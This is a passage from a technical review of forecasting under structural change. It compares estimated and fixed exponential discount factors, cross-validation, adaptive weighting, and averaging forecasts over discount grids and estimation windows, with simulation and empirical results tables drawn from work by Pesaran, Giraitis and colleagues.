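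The changes contain little information about γ when drift is slow. As γ rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the correlation between neighbouring changes moves only from −0.488 to −0.500, while its standard error in 100 observations is about 0.07. Maximum likelihood estimates γ more precisely because it uses the whole pattern of the data. Its standard error is roughly √((1−γ²)/T), which for T = 100 is 0.06 at γ = 0.80 and 0.02 at γ = 0.98. But at γ = 0.98 the gain, 1 − γ, is also only 0.02, so the estimate could easily be 0.96, which doubles the gain, or 1, which means no discounting.

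Pesaran and colleagues measured how much this worsens forecasts in their simulations of drifting averages. For samples of 100 observations, the table gives MSFEs relative to those from equal weights. It also covers their robust weights, which need no discount factor.

| Method | True γ = 0.80 | True γ = 0.90 | True γ = 0.95 | True γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights, drift known | 0.458 | 0.777 | 0.949 | 0.996 |
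| Estimated γ | 0.469 | 0.804 | 0.974 | 1.014 |
| Robust weights | 0.626 | 0.829 | 0.953 | 0.999 |
| γ fixed at 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| γ fixed at 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| γ fixed at 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first three rows come from simulations, and the last three from the MSFE formula for a drifting average. Where the two can be compared, the formula gives values up to 0.025 higher, so small differences between the two groups of rows mean little.

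Estimating γ clearly helps when drift is fast. At a true γ of 0.80, estimation more than halves the MSFE, while fixing γ at 0.99 reduces it by only 14%. When drift is slow, fixing γ at 0.95 works about as well as estimating it. Even fixing γ at 0.90 gives a result within about 0.02 of the one from estimation in all four columns.

Estimating γ works better in longer samples. With 200 observations, the relative MSFEs are 0.290, 0.627, 0.890 and 1.002. With 50, they are 0.702, 0.970, 1.037 and 1.016, so the improvement is large only when drift is fastest.

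### Cross-validation on past forecast errors

A regression with predictors has no such shortcut, but the forecaster can check which discount factor would have worked best recently. Pesaran and colleagues, following Branch and Evans, call this cross-validation. In their simulations they try gains of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. For each gain, they forecast each of the last 25 observations using only the data before it. They then make the actual forecast with the gain that had the lowest MSFE over those 25 forecasts.

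Twenty-five forecast errors are too few to detect small differences in accuracy. Suppose average growth is constant, there are about 100 quarters of data, and the forecaster compares only γ = 0.95 with equal weights. The true MSFE is 0.016 higher at γ = 0.95 than with equal weights, but the difference measured over 25 forecasts has a standard error of about 0.05, so γ = 0.95 would look better in more than a third of samples. With a grid of 99 gains, it is even more likely that one of them would look better by chance.

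The next table shows the results for a regression with one predictor, no intercept and a single break of size s in the coefficient.

| Observations | Observations after the break | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 or 3 | 1.306 | 1.144 | 0.985 |
| 50 | 5 | 1.295 | 1.087 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.118 | 0.999 | 0.774 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.094 | 0.911 | 0.590 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.017 | 0.892 | 0.559 |
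| 200 | 20 | 1.001 | 0.854 | 0.560 |

In the same six designs, robust weights gave 0.97 to 0.98 for the small break, 0.90 to 0.93 for the medium break and 0.77 to 0.85 for the large break. Cross-validation therefore does better than robust weights for large breaks once there are 100 observations, and worse for small breaks at every sample length.

Slow adaptation cannot explain the 31% loss in the first row, because equal weights adapt even more slowly. The loss must come from gains that are too high. At a gain of 0.99, the estimated coefficient is close to the newest y divided by the newest x, which can be enormous if x is near zero.

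The recursion that Pesaran and colleagues print may add to the problem, because it scales each update by the old value of R, the weighted mean of x², which excludes the newest x². If the gain is 0.5, the old R is 0.3 and the new x is 2, updating with the new R moves the coefficient 93% of the way to the value that would fit the newest observation exactly. Updating with the old R moves it 6.7 times the full distance. At a gain of 0.01 the difference is usually harmless. A grid that stopped at a gain of 0.10 or 0.20 would exclude the most dangerous choices.

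### The yield curve in nine countries

Pesaran and colleagues also used cross-validation when they used the yield curve to forecast GDP growth over the next one, two, three or four quarters. Their forecasts cover Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The data begin in 1979, and the forecasts run from 1994 to 2009.

The first version used a separate gain for each country and horizon, chosen using the last 40 quarters before 1994. The second used the same gain for all nine countries at each horizon, the average of their separate gains. The table gives relative MSFEs, with each country weighted by its GDP.

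| Method | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gain for each country | 2.612 | 1.192 | 1.305 | 1.298 |
| Average gain for all countries | 0.878 | 1.154 | 1.161 | 1.454 |
| Robust weights, one break | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.932 | 0.970 |
| Robust weights, two breaks | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.954 | 0.973 |
| Average over estimation windows | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.008 |
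| Best weights, estimated breaks | 0.947 | 1.026 | 1.052 | 1.048 |
| Post-break data, estimated dates | 1.111 | 1.131 | 1.118 | 1.076 |

At the one-quarter horizon, separate gains did far worse than any other method, and the average gain did best. If every country counts equally, the figure for separate gains rises to 4.389, so the worst failures were in the smaller economies. With the same weighting, the average gain gives 0.924 at one quarter, but 1.392, 1.365 and 2.024 at the longer horizons.

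Results also varied a great deal over time, as the GDP-weighted figures for three sub-periods show.

| Period | Horizon | Separate gains | Average gain | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2000 | 1 quarter | 0.976 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| 2001–2006 | 1 quarter | 1.283 | 1.064 | 0.989 |
| 2007–2009 | 1 quarter | 3.163 | 0.848 | 0.889 |
| 1994–2000 | 4 quarters | 1.488 | 2.538 | 0.797 |
| 2001–2006 | 4 quarters | 3.401 | 3.084 | 1.322 |
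| 2007–2009 | 4 quarters | 0.961 | 0.912 | 0.978 |

Most of the increase in one-quarter-ahead errors from using separate gains came during the financial crisis. The sub-period figures imply an overall relative MSFE of about 2.2 for that method, rather than the printed 2.612, but the ranking is the same either way. The crisis also dominates the overall averages, because the last three years are less than a fifth of the sample but contribute 55% of the squared one-quarter-ahead errors under equal weights.

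Pesaran and colleagues do not explain why averaging the gains works at a one-quarter horizon but fails at longer ones. It may be because the observations overlap. Four-quarter growth rates starting one quarter apart share three quarters of data, so their errors are correlated, and a weighted mean of these errors is noisier than one of independent errors. The next table gives this noise for an intercept-only regression, as a share of the error variance at each horizon, assuming that single-quarter errors are independent.

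| Gain | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.096 |
| 0.20 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.344 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.688 |
| 0.90 | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.950 |

At one quarter, noise rises increasingly fast as the gain increases, so a very high gain in one country adds more noise than the same excess spread over nine countries. At two quarters, noise equals the gain, so it makes no difference how the excess is spread. At four quarters, noise rises steeply at first and then flattens, so spreading the excess adds more noise than leaving it in one country.

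Suppose eight countries choose a gain of 0.05 and one chooses 0.90, which makes the average 0.144. Using the average gain for every country then lowers mean noise from 0.114 to 0.078 at one quarter but raises it from 0.191 to 0.259 at four. In the actual results, too, the average gain was much better than separate gains at one quarter, slightly better at two and worse at four.

Overlap also worsens the average gain relative to equal weights. At a gain of 0.05, overlap makes the noise almost four times as large, and 40 overlapping four-quarter forecasts contain only about as much information as ten separate ones. The gains are therefore less reliable at longer horizons, where a bad choice at the low end of the range does more harm.

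The improvements from the average gain at one quarter and from robust weights at one and two quarters are statistically significant by the paper's test. The test assumes that results in different countries are independent, which is hard to accept for 2007–2009, when growth collapsed almost everywhere at once. It therefore probably overstates the evidence.

### The adaptive rule

Eklund and colleagues had used preset discount factors in their comparisons. Two of them, Kapetanios and Price, then worked with Liudas Giraitis on choosing γ from the data. The rule of Giraitis and colleagues picks the γ that minimizes

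Q(γ) = (1/n) Σ (y_t − ŷ_t(γ))²

Here ŷ_t(γ) is the exponentially weighted mean of all values before t, and the sum covers the last n observations. In the theory, n is nearly the full sample size. The procedure is cross-validation over a long period. The new part is a proof that it works for many kinds of change, even if the forecaster doesn't know which kind is present.

The proof measures memory by H, where γ = e^(−1/H), so γ = 0.95 corresponds to H = 19.5. In large samples, the quantity being minimized is approximately

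error variance + A H^m / T^p + B/H

The middle term is the error from outdated data, and the last is estimation noise. The constants depend on how the average changes. With independent errors, the chosen memory behaves as follows.

| Change in the average | Chosen memory H as the sample grows |
|---|---|
| Random walk with steps of fixed size | Stays bounded |
| Random walk with steps proportional to 1/√T | Grows in proportion to √T |
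| Smooth, bounded trend | Grows in proportion to T^(2/3) |
| One break, more than about √T observations ago | Grows in proportion to √T |

In these cases, the MSFE with the chosen H approaches the MSFE with the best fixed H, and the minimum of Q estimates that MSFE. The theorem does not establish how close the two MSFEs are at T = 100, and the difference matters when discounting could improve the forecast by only a few per cent.

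The rule also responds to a break with a delay. For the rolling-window version, Giraitis and colleagues calculate this delay as √(3T)/s observations, where T is the sample size and s is the size of the break in standard deviations. For a break of one standard deviation in a sample of 200 quarters, the delay is about six years. In a simulation with such a break 40 quarters before the end of the sample, exponential weights with the chosen γ had a relative MSFE of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the post-break mean. Starting the sum in Q later shortens the delay, and one of their extensions chooses the starting date together with H.

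A low chosen γ may reflect autocorrelated errors rather than a change in the average. When errors are autocorrelated, the last few values help to predict the next one even if the average is constant. In an autoregression, heavy discounting becomes worthwhile once the coefficient exceeds one third. In simulations with a coefficient of 0.7 and a constant average, the adaptive rule gave a relative MSFE of 0.632. A simple autoregression did better, at 0.556, because it models the dependence directly.

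The loss of accuracy from choosing γ is easiest to see when the errors are independent. The next table gives average MSFEs, relative to those of the plain mean of all past data, for forecasts of the last 100 observations in samples of 200.

| Process | Chosen γ | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant average | 1.085 | 1.003 | 1.040 | 1.102 |
| Break of one standard deviation at the midpoint | 0.791 | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
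| Drift, δ = 0.17 | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.595 | 0.592 |
| Drift, δ = 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.592 | 0.271 | 0.211 |
| Random walk without noise | 0.042 | 0.562 | 0.192 | 0.104 |

The values of γ in the column headings differ from those printed in the original table, which are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. The original results for γ = 0.5 are almost the same as those from using only the last observation, which is equivalent to γ = 0. The other results also fit a γ twice as far below 1 as the printed value.

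Choosing γ from the data makes forecasts 8.5% worse when nothing changes, and some fixed value does better in the rows with a break or moderate drift. But the best fixed value differs from row to row, and the chosen γ never does very badly. Choosing γ this way is most useful to a forecaster who has many series that behave differently and no time to study each one.

The empirical test in the 2013 version of the study covers 97 quarterly US series, with forecasts from 1992 to 2008. The table compares several methods with a first-order autoregression estimated on all past data. The last two columns show the number of series on which the difference was statistically significant.

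| Method | Mean relative MSFE | Median | Range | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen γ | 0.883 | 0.979 | 0.07–1.40 | 22 | 4 |
| Chosen γ with an autoregressive term | 0.913 | 0.987 | 0.06–2.44 | 21 | 2 |
| Fixed γ, printed as 0.95 | 2.000 | 1.015 | 0.35–13.23 | 19 | 32 |
| Fixed γ, printed as 0.80 | 1.126 | 1.049 | 0.19–3.24 | 23 | 24 |

The typical improvement is about 2%. The mean relative MSFE is much lower than that suggests because a minority of series improved greatly, especially the gaps between various interest rates and the federal funds rate. For the gap between top-rated corporate bond yields and the funds rate, the relative MSFE was 0.073. An autoregression with a coefficient near 1 would have forecast a value close to the last one observed, so a ratio this low implies that the full-sample autoregression fitted the later data very badly.

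The large means for fixed γ also come from a few series, since a slowly moving average forecasts very persistent series poorly. These forecasts are good evidence that choosing γ protects against large mistakes. But they use only each series' own past, so they provide little evidence about coefficients on predictors such as the yield curve.

### Weights that need not decline with age

Giraitis and colleagues also drop the exponential shape. Let d_j be the gap between the average j quarters ago and the present one, in standard deviations of the error. The best weights minimize squared bias plus noise,

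(Σ w_j d_j)² + Σ w_j²

while adding up to one. The solution makes each weight proportional to

1 − d_j × Σd / (1 + Σd²)

where the sums cover all past observations. Age does not appear in the formula. An old observation gets full weight if the average was then at its present level.

Suppose the average was at its present level for 40 quarters, was one standard deviation higher for the next 40, and has been at its present level again for the last 20. Each quarter at the present level gets 1.64% of the weight, regardless of its age, and each quarter at the higher level gets 0.04%. These weights give an MSFE of 1.016, compared with 1.050 for the last 20 quarters alone and 1.125 for exponential weights with γ = 0.95.

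In practice the forecaster has to estimate every gap, for example by smoothing the series, and assume that today's average equals the latest estimate. In simulations with independent errors, the flexible weights beat the adaptive exponential weights in eight of eleven cases, mostly by small margins. They did much worse with strongly autocorrelated errors, because their derivation assumes independence.

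On the 97 US series, their median relative MSFE was 1.059 and their mean was 2.084. They were significantly worse than the autoregression for 36 series and better for 12. Applying them to the residuals of an autoregression lowered the median to 1.002 and the mean to 0.904. The autoregressive step evidently matters more than the freedom to give old data high weights.

### Estimated weights in 2025 and 2026

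An R package from 2026 automates the adaptive rule. The version described by Dalla, Giraitis and Kapetanios in *Adaptive forecasting* chooses γ anew for each forecast by minimizing squared errors over the last 50 observations. It can then fit an autoregression of up to three lags to the remaining errors. In one simulated example with a slowly changing mean and negatively autocorrelated noise, adding the autoregression lowered the MSFE from 0.39 to 0.29.

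The default of 50 observations is a compromise between using nearly all past errors, as in the theory, and reacting quickly. It covers more than 12 years of quarterly data but only about four years of monthly data. With 50 errors, the standard error in the earlier comparison of γ = 0.95 with equal weights would fall from 0.05 to about 0.036, which is still more than twice the true difference. A user whose series changes slowly has reason to lengthen the period.

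Artemova, Blasques and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of flexible rolling-window estimation and forecasting*, let the weights depend on the state of the economy as well as on age. In one version, the weight on an observation is

γ^age × ρ in an expansion, and γ^age × (1−ρ) in a recession

If ρ is below 0.5, recessions get more weight. The forecaster chooses γ and ρ by cross-validation. If the model is correctly specified, the weights approach equal values as the samples grow.

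They tested this on monthly growth in US industrial production from January 2008 to June 2009, with γ set to 1 so that only the recession weights mattered. They used the years 2000 to 2007 to choose ρ. For one-month forecasts from the one-lag autoregression, estimated on data from 1950 to 1999, they chose a ρ of 0.061. Each recession month therefore counted about 15 times as much as an expansion month, and the 14% of months in recession received 72% of the total weight.

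For four models estimated on those 50 years of data, squaring the ratios of root errors gives relative MSFEs of 0.73 to 0.88 at one month and 0.65 to 0.67 at three months. With only 25 years of data, all four models forecast worse at one month than they did with equal weights, with relative MSFEs of 1.20 to 1.49, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The shorter sample contains 33 recession months instead of 85, so weighting recessions heavily leaves far less data to estimate from.

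The test covers 18 months, all in recession, and the only recession in the period used to choose ρ lasted eight months. Artemova and colleagues also report improvements in expansions, for other series and in the pandemic, where simple exponential weights were enough to help. Recession weights are also hard to use in real time because the official recession dates arrive late. The National Bureau of Economic Research announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. Until such an announcement, the forecaster has to predict the recession indicator too, and errors in that prediction affect the weights.

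## Averaging forecasts over a grid of discount factors

A forecaster who can't tell which discount factor is best can list several plausible values, called a discount grid, and average the forecasts they produce.

1. Choose the grid, for example γ = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99.
2. Estimate the same regression once with each discount factor, using all the data.
3. Make a forecast from each set of coefficients.
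4. Take the simple mean of the forecasts.

The grid stays the same from quarter to quarter. The extra computation is small because the recursion stores only b and R for each discount factor. The method does not estimate γ, so the forecast avoids the errors of estimating it.

Averaging over a grid of discount factors means making a separate forecast with each factor and then averaging the forecasts. In their yield-curve study, Pesaran and colleagues instead averaged the discount factors themselves across countries.

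### The light and heavy grids

Chudik and colleagues use two grids and take the simple mean of the forecasts over each. Their light grid runs from λ = 0.975 to 1 in steps of 0.005, and their heavy grid runs from 0.95 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Because they apply λ to the data rather than to the squared errors, γ equals λ².

| Light grid, λ | γ | Half-life in periods | Heavy grid, λ | γ | Half-life in periods |
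|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 0.951 | 13.7 | 0.95 | 0.903 | 6.8 |
| 0.980 | 0.960 | 17.2 | 0.96 | 0.922 | 8.5 |
| 0.985 | 0.970 | 22.9 | 0.97 | 0.941 | 11.4 |
| 0.990 | 0.980 | 34.5 | 0.98 | 0.960 | 17.2 |
| 0.995 | 0.990 | 69.1 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 | none |

The light grid covers values of γ from roughly 0.95 to 1 and the heavy grid 0.90 to 1. Both include γ = 1, which weights all observations equally, so one sixth of each average comes from a forecast without discounting. Chudik and colleagues present exponential weights as an example and do not argue for them over other ways of discounting.

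### The error of an average

Let f_1 to f_K be the forecasts from K discount factors, f̄ their mean and y the outcome. Each member's error, y − f_k, equals the error of the mean, y − f̄, minus the member's distance from the mean, f_k − f̄. Squaring this and averaging over the members gives

(y − f̄)² = (1/K) Σ (y − f_k)² − (1/K) Σ (f_k − f̄)²

The cross term drops out because the members' deviations from the average forecast add up to zero. The squared error of the average forecast is therefore the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts.

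Suppose three discount factors give growth forecasts of 1.8%, 2.1% and 2.7%, and growth turns out to be 3%. The squared errors of the three forecasts are 1.44, 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.78. The mean forecast is 2.2%, with a squared error of 0.64. The difference of 0.14 is the variance of the three forecasts around their mean.

This holds for every forecast and every outcome, whether coefficients drift, break or stay constant. The average forecast is therefore at least as accurate, in expectation, as one made with a discount factor picked from the grid at random. But it can be less accurate than the best member. In the example, the forecast of 2.7% was much better than the mean, and a forecaster with good reason to choose its discount factor should have used it.

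### Averaged weights

In a regression with only an intercept, each forecast is a weighted mean of past values, so the average forecast is too. Its weight on each observation is the mean of the individual forecasts' weights on that observation. The next table gives these weights for 100 quarters of data, along with the robust weights that Pesaran and colleagues derived for a break at an unknown date.

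| Age in quarters | γ = 0.95 | Light grid | Heavy grid | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 99 | 0.03% | 0.36% | 0.23% | 0.01% |

The weights in a single exponential halve at regular intervals, but the weights in an average of exponentials fall quickly at first and slowly later. With the heavy grid, the weight halves over the first ten quarters, but from age 50 quarters it takes 49 quarters to halve. Most of the weight on new data comes from the members with low discount factors, and most of the weight on old data from those with high ones.

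The robust weights also fall quickly and then slowly, and averaging over a suitable grid can match them more closely than any single exponential can. Over 100 quarters, the sum of squared differences from the robust weights is about 0.0003 for the closest single discount factor, γ = 0.963, and 0.0002 for the average of the weights from γ = 0.94 and γ = 0.98. The two published grids fit worse, at 0.0012 for the light one and 0.0006 for the heavy one. The resemblance to the robust weights depends on the grid, so it is not a general argument for averaging.

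With one predictor and no intercept, the average forecast equals the forecast from a single weighted regression. The weight on each squared error is the mean of γ^age/R over the grid, where R is the denominator of the coefficient estimate for each discount factor γ. With several predictors, R is a matrix that differs across discount factors, and in general no single set of weights gives the same forecast.

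### A worked example

The table compares the forecast averaged over γ = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 with the forecasts from each value alone, for an intercept-only regression and 100 quarters of data. Average growth changes ten quarters before the end of the sample in the two columns with a break, and drifts in the last column.

| Forecast | No change | Break, s = 0.2 | Break, s = 1 | Drift, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
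| γ = 0.90 | 1.053 | 1.057 | 1.174 | 1.105 |
| γ = 0.95 | 1.026 | 1.040 | 1.382 | 1.127 |
| γ = 0.99 | 1.011 | 1.040 | 1.732 | 1.272 |
| Mean of the three MSFEs | 1.030 | 1.046 | 1.429 | 1.168 |
| Average forecast | 1.024 | 1.038 | 1.381 | 1.138 |
| Equal weights | 1.010 | 1.042 | 1.820 | 1.348 |

The first step in finding the MSFE of the average forecast is to calculate its bias. The total weight on pre-break data is 0.349 at γ = 0.90, 0.596 at γ = 0.95 and 0.849 at γ = 0.99. The mean of these weights is 0.598, so the bias is 0.598s.

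The noise takes more work, because all three forecasts use the same past errors. For two discount factors γ_i and γ_j, the covariance of the noise is the sum of the products of their weights:

(1−γ_i)(1−γ_j)(1−(γ_iγ_j)^T) / ((1−γ_i^T)(1−γ_j^T)(1−γ_iγ_j))

The noise of the average forecast is the mean of this expression over all nine pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. The result is 0.0238, compared with 0.0259 for γ = 0.95 alone.

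At s = 0.2, the average forecast is very slightly more accurate than all three members and equal weights, but γ = 0.97 alone would do just as well. At s = 1, the average is about as accurate as γ = 0.95 and much less accurate than γ = 0.90. The spread here is 0.048, of which 0.042 comes from differences in bias and 0.006 from noise.

When nothing changes, weighting all observations equally is best, and averaging the forecasts raises the MSFE by 0.014. Of the cases in the table, drift is the least favorable to the average relative to its members. Two of the three members beat the average, because γ = 0.99 keeps so much outdated data that including it makes the average less accurate. Averaging reduces errors that differ between members, but under drift the members all lag in the same direction, some much more than others.

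In simulations by Pesaran and colleagues, averaging does better than estimating the discount factor γ after breaks of 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, with relative MSFEs of 0.918 and 0.759, compared with 0.984 and 0.847. After a break of 2 standard deviations, averaging does worse, with a relative MSFE of 0.578 compared with 0.337. After a break that large, the estimate of γ can fall well below 0.90, and the average cannot adjust to match it.

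### Averaging over estimation windows

Most of the theory and evidence concerns a related method, which averages forecasts over estimation windows instead of discount factors. The forecaster estimates the model on a short recent window, then on longer ones up to the full sample, and takes the simple mean of the forecasts. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed this for cases where the date of the last break is unknown. Pesaran and Pick describe Clark and McCracken's method, which averages forecasts from one expanding and one rolling window, as a limited version of it.

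The observations in the shortest window all get the same weight, because every window includes them. The weight on earlier observations falls with age, because fewer windows include them.

Pesaran and Pick prove that after a single break in the mean, averaging forecasts over estimation windows always gives a smaller bias than forecasting from the full sample. Each window's bias is proportional to its share of pre-break data, and the full sample has the largest share, so the average bias across windows must be smaller. The same argument applies to a grid of discount factors. Pre-break data get the most weight at γ = 1, so averaging that forecast with one from any lower discount factor reduces the bias.

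If the error variance is constant, the forecast is also noisier than one from the full sample, so the net effect depends on the size of the break. The next table gives the MSFEs implied by Pesaran and Pick's exact results, again for 100 observations with a break ten observations before the end.

| Break size, s | Equal weights | Windows of 5 to 100 | Windows of 10 to 100 | Average of γ = 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 |
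|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.010 | 1.018 | 1.017 | 1.024 |
| 0.2 | 1.042 | 1.037 | 1.038 | 1.038 |
| 0.4 | 1.140 | 1.097 | 1.105 | 1.081 |
| 1 | 1.820 | 1.511 | 1.565 | 1.381 |

Averaging over windows discounts past observations less heavily than averaging over this grid, so it increases forecast error less when there is no break and reduces it less after a large one. It is also less sensitive to the forecaster's choices. Raising the shortest window from five to ten observations adds 0.05 to the MSFE at s = 1, while raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.35. The number of windows also has little effect. The MSFE at s = 1 is 1.481 with ten evenly spaced windows and 1.511 with all 96.

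Pesaran and Pick extend the result to a regression in which the coefficient on one predictor breaks. In a long sample with few post-break observations, averaging forecasts over windows again gives a lower MSFE than using a single window that starts before the break. Their proof requires a predictor that does not depend on past errors, so it does not cover autoregressions.

They also consider many breaks at random dates. An earlier version of the paper, *Forecasting Random Walks Under Drift Instability* (Pesaran and Pick, 2008), shows that averaging over windows of every length halves the expected bias if breaks tend to go in one direction. The published version implies a larger reduction, but its derivation multiplies two averages as if they were independent, which they are not. If breaks go up as often as down, the expected bias is zero with either method, but the squared bias in any particular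 sample is not, so this result alone does not show which method forecasts better.

### A direct test on inflation

In the 2008 version, Pesaran and Pick also test discount grids directly, by forecasting monthly consumer price inflation one month ahead in 21 OECD countries from February 1993 to October 2007. Every forecast uses the latest eight years of data and a model with only an intercept. In the published article, they replaced this test with an application to stock index futures.

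They average over two grids with steps of 0.002, one from 0.95 to 1 with 26 values and the other from 0.98 to 1 with 11. They compare both averages with forecasts that use a single γ of 0.95 or 0.98, and with averages over windows. The table summarizes the results across countries as relative MSFEs, obtained by squaring the ratios of root MSFEs. The benchmark weights the same eight years equally.

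| Method | Mean relative MSFE | Median | Highest | Countries above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95 | 0.932 | 0.969 | 1.028 | 5 |
| γ = 0.98 | 0.951 | 0.973 | 1.008 | 3 |
| Average, 0.95 to 1 | 0.946 | 0.971 | 1.011 | 3 |
| Average, 0.98 to 1 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 1.003 | 2 |
| Average over windows | 0.938 | 0.965 | 1.013 | 3 |

The wider grid did slightly better than γ = 0.98 and slightly worse than γ = 0.95. Iceland, Italy, Portugal and Sweden account for nearly all of the difference. In the other 17 countries, the mean relative MSFE is between 0.978 and 0.980 for all three methods.

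Iceland illustrates the pattern in the four countries. With equal weights, the forecasts had an average bias of 0.14 percentage points a month. The wider grid cut this bias to 0.06 points and γ = 0.95 cut it to 0.01. The MSFE fell by 31% with the grid and by 42% with γ = 0.95. In Denmark and the Netherlands, however, discounting raised the MSFE by 2.8% with γ = 0.95 and by about 1% with the grid. Both the gains and the losses from discounting were therefore smaller with the grid than with γ = 0.95.

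The significance tests are consistent with these results. At the 5% level, the printed statistics show that the wider grid did worse than γ = 0.95 in the four countries with large gains and better in Denmark and the Netherlands, although the paper's text gives the counts as five worse and one better. By the same tests, the wider grid did better than γ = 0.98 in five countries and worse in none. Averaging over windows of about ten months and longer did better than the wider grid in five countries and worse in none.

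The narrower grid did poorly because all its discount factors gave the observations close to equal weights, so averaging the forecasts added little. With 96 months of data, even γ = 0.98 has an effective sample size of 74 months.

The wider grid had a related problem because its best-performing value, γ = 0.95, was also its lowest. Every other member therefore discounted too little in the countries where discounting mattered most. A grid centered on 0.95 would have been a fairer test of averaging, though Pesaran and Pick could not have known that in advance. They also report separate results for only two of the 26 discount factors, so readers cannot tell how the average compared with a typical member.

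The later test on stock index futures used single discount factors rather than a grid. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on 20 indices and found almost no difference in accuracy between averaging forecasts over windows, discounting with γ = 0.95 or γ = 0.99, and using an expanding window. Returns are so noisy that the treatment of old data has little effect on the total error.

### Global and Swiss macroeconomic models

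The larger applications average over both models and estimation windows. Pesaran, Schuermann and Smith (2008), in *Forecasting Economic and Financial Variables with Global VARs*, forecast output, inflation, interest rates, share prices and exchange rates in 33 countries, grouped into 26 regions. They estimate 19 versions of a model that links the countries through trade, each on ten windows, and average the resulting 190 forecasts of each variable.

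The table gives the share of the 190 individual forecasts that had a larger root MSFE than the average, taken across all countries.

| Variable | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 67% | 60% |
| Inflation | 75% | 62% |
| Short-term interest rate | 73% | 67% |
| Long-term interest rate | 66% | 59% |
| Real share prices | 74% | 54% |
| Real exchange rate | 68% | 65% |

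The average was therefore usually better than a random choice among the 190, but a substantial minority of them beat it. It rarely beat all of them, though it did for US output one quarter ahead. It also beat two reference models estimated on the longest window for every variable. However, the forecasts cover only the eight quarters of 2004 and 2005, and the significance tests pool countries as if their errors were independent.

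Averaging over windows can have contributed little to the gain. The windows start between early 1979 and mid-1981, so at the end of 2003 the shortest has 91 quarters and the longest 100. In an intercept-only regression with a break ten quarters ago, averaging over these ten windows would leave 89.5% of the weight on pre-break data, compared with 90% for the longest window alone. Pesaran and colleagues also found that, at the one-quarter horizon, the double average beat the average over windows of either reference model for every variable, which suggests that most of the gain came from combining models.

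*Assessing Forecast Uncertainties in a VECX Model for Switzerland* (Assenmacher-Wesche and Pesaran, 2007) gives estimation windows a larger role. It forecasts Swiss output growth, inflation and the short-term interest rate from 2000 to 2006, using 288 versions of a model that combines long-run relationships from economic theory with short-run dynamics. It estimates each version on twelve windows, which start a year apart between late 1965 and late 1976. At the end of 1999, the windows are 93 to 137 quarters long.

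They conclude that averaging over windows improves forecasts at least as much as averaging over models, and that doing both is better still. For output growth and the interest rate, averaging over windows as well as models reduced errors further, especially at longer horizons. For inflation, averaging over models on the longest window was almost as good as averaging over both.

Choosing a single window would have been risky. Forecasts from windows starting in late 1973 and late 1974, around the first oil shock, had comparatively large errors, but the main reference model forecast output and inflation relatively well with windows that started after 1974. A forecaster in 2000 could not have known this, and the best combination of model and window differed across variables. Assenmacher-Wesche and Pesaran therefore describe averaging over windows as a hedge against choosing a bad one.

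However, in the versions that impose economic theory on the long-run relationships, they kept the long-run coefficients fixed at their full-sample values and re-estimated only the short-run ones for each window. The result shows that the starting date of the data matters for short-run dynamics, but it is less useful for deciding what to do when the long-run relationships themselves change.

None of these three studies isolates the gain from averaging over a grid of discount factors in the kind of regression that macroeconomists usually forecast with. The global and Swiss studies do not use discount factors, and the inflation test has no predictors. The theory suggests that the method should also work in such regressions, but the size of the gain is unknown.

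### Choosing the endpoints

With a grid, the forecaster chooses a range of discount factors instead of a single one. The lowest value limits how quickly the average forecast can adapt, and the highest limits how much noise it can avoid. The next table applies the light and heavy grids to the worked example and shows the effect of leaving equal weights out of the heavy grid.

| Grid | No change | Break, s = 0.2 | Break, s = 1 | Drift, δ = 0.1 |
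|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.014 | 1.037 | 1.583 | 1.197 |
| Heavy | 1.023 | 1.038 | 1.402 | 1.142 |
| Heavy without γ = 1 | 1.028 | 1.041 | 1.340 | 1.123 |

Moving from the light grid to the heavy one raises forecast error by 0.009 when nothing has changed and lowers it by 0.18 after a break of one standard deviation. Leaving out equal weights raises it by another 0.005 without a change and lowers it by another 0.06 after the break. The heavier grids seem to protect against breaks with little loss of accuracy otherwise, but the example has only one coefficient, and the loss from heavy discounting grows with the number of coefficients.

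The discount factors in a grid can also all be too low. Eklund and colleagues tested an average of forecasts with γ = 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, which did badly when there was no structural break because all three values discounted past observations too fast.

Half-lives are a practical way to set the range of γ. A forecaster might find it plausible that relationships lose half their relevance in two to fifteen years, which corresponds to γ between about 0.92 and 0.99 in quarterly data and between about 0.97 and 0.996 in monthly data. Using the heavy grid unchanged on monthly data would include a half-life of less than seven months.

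### Spacing and weights

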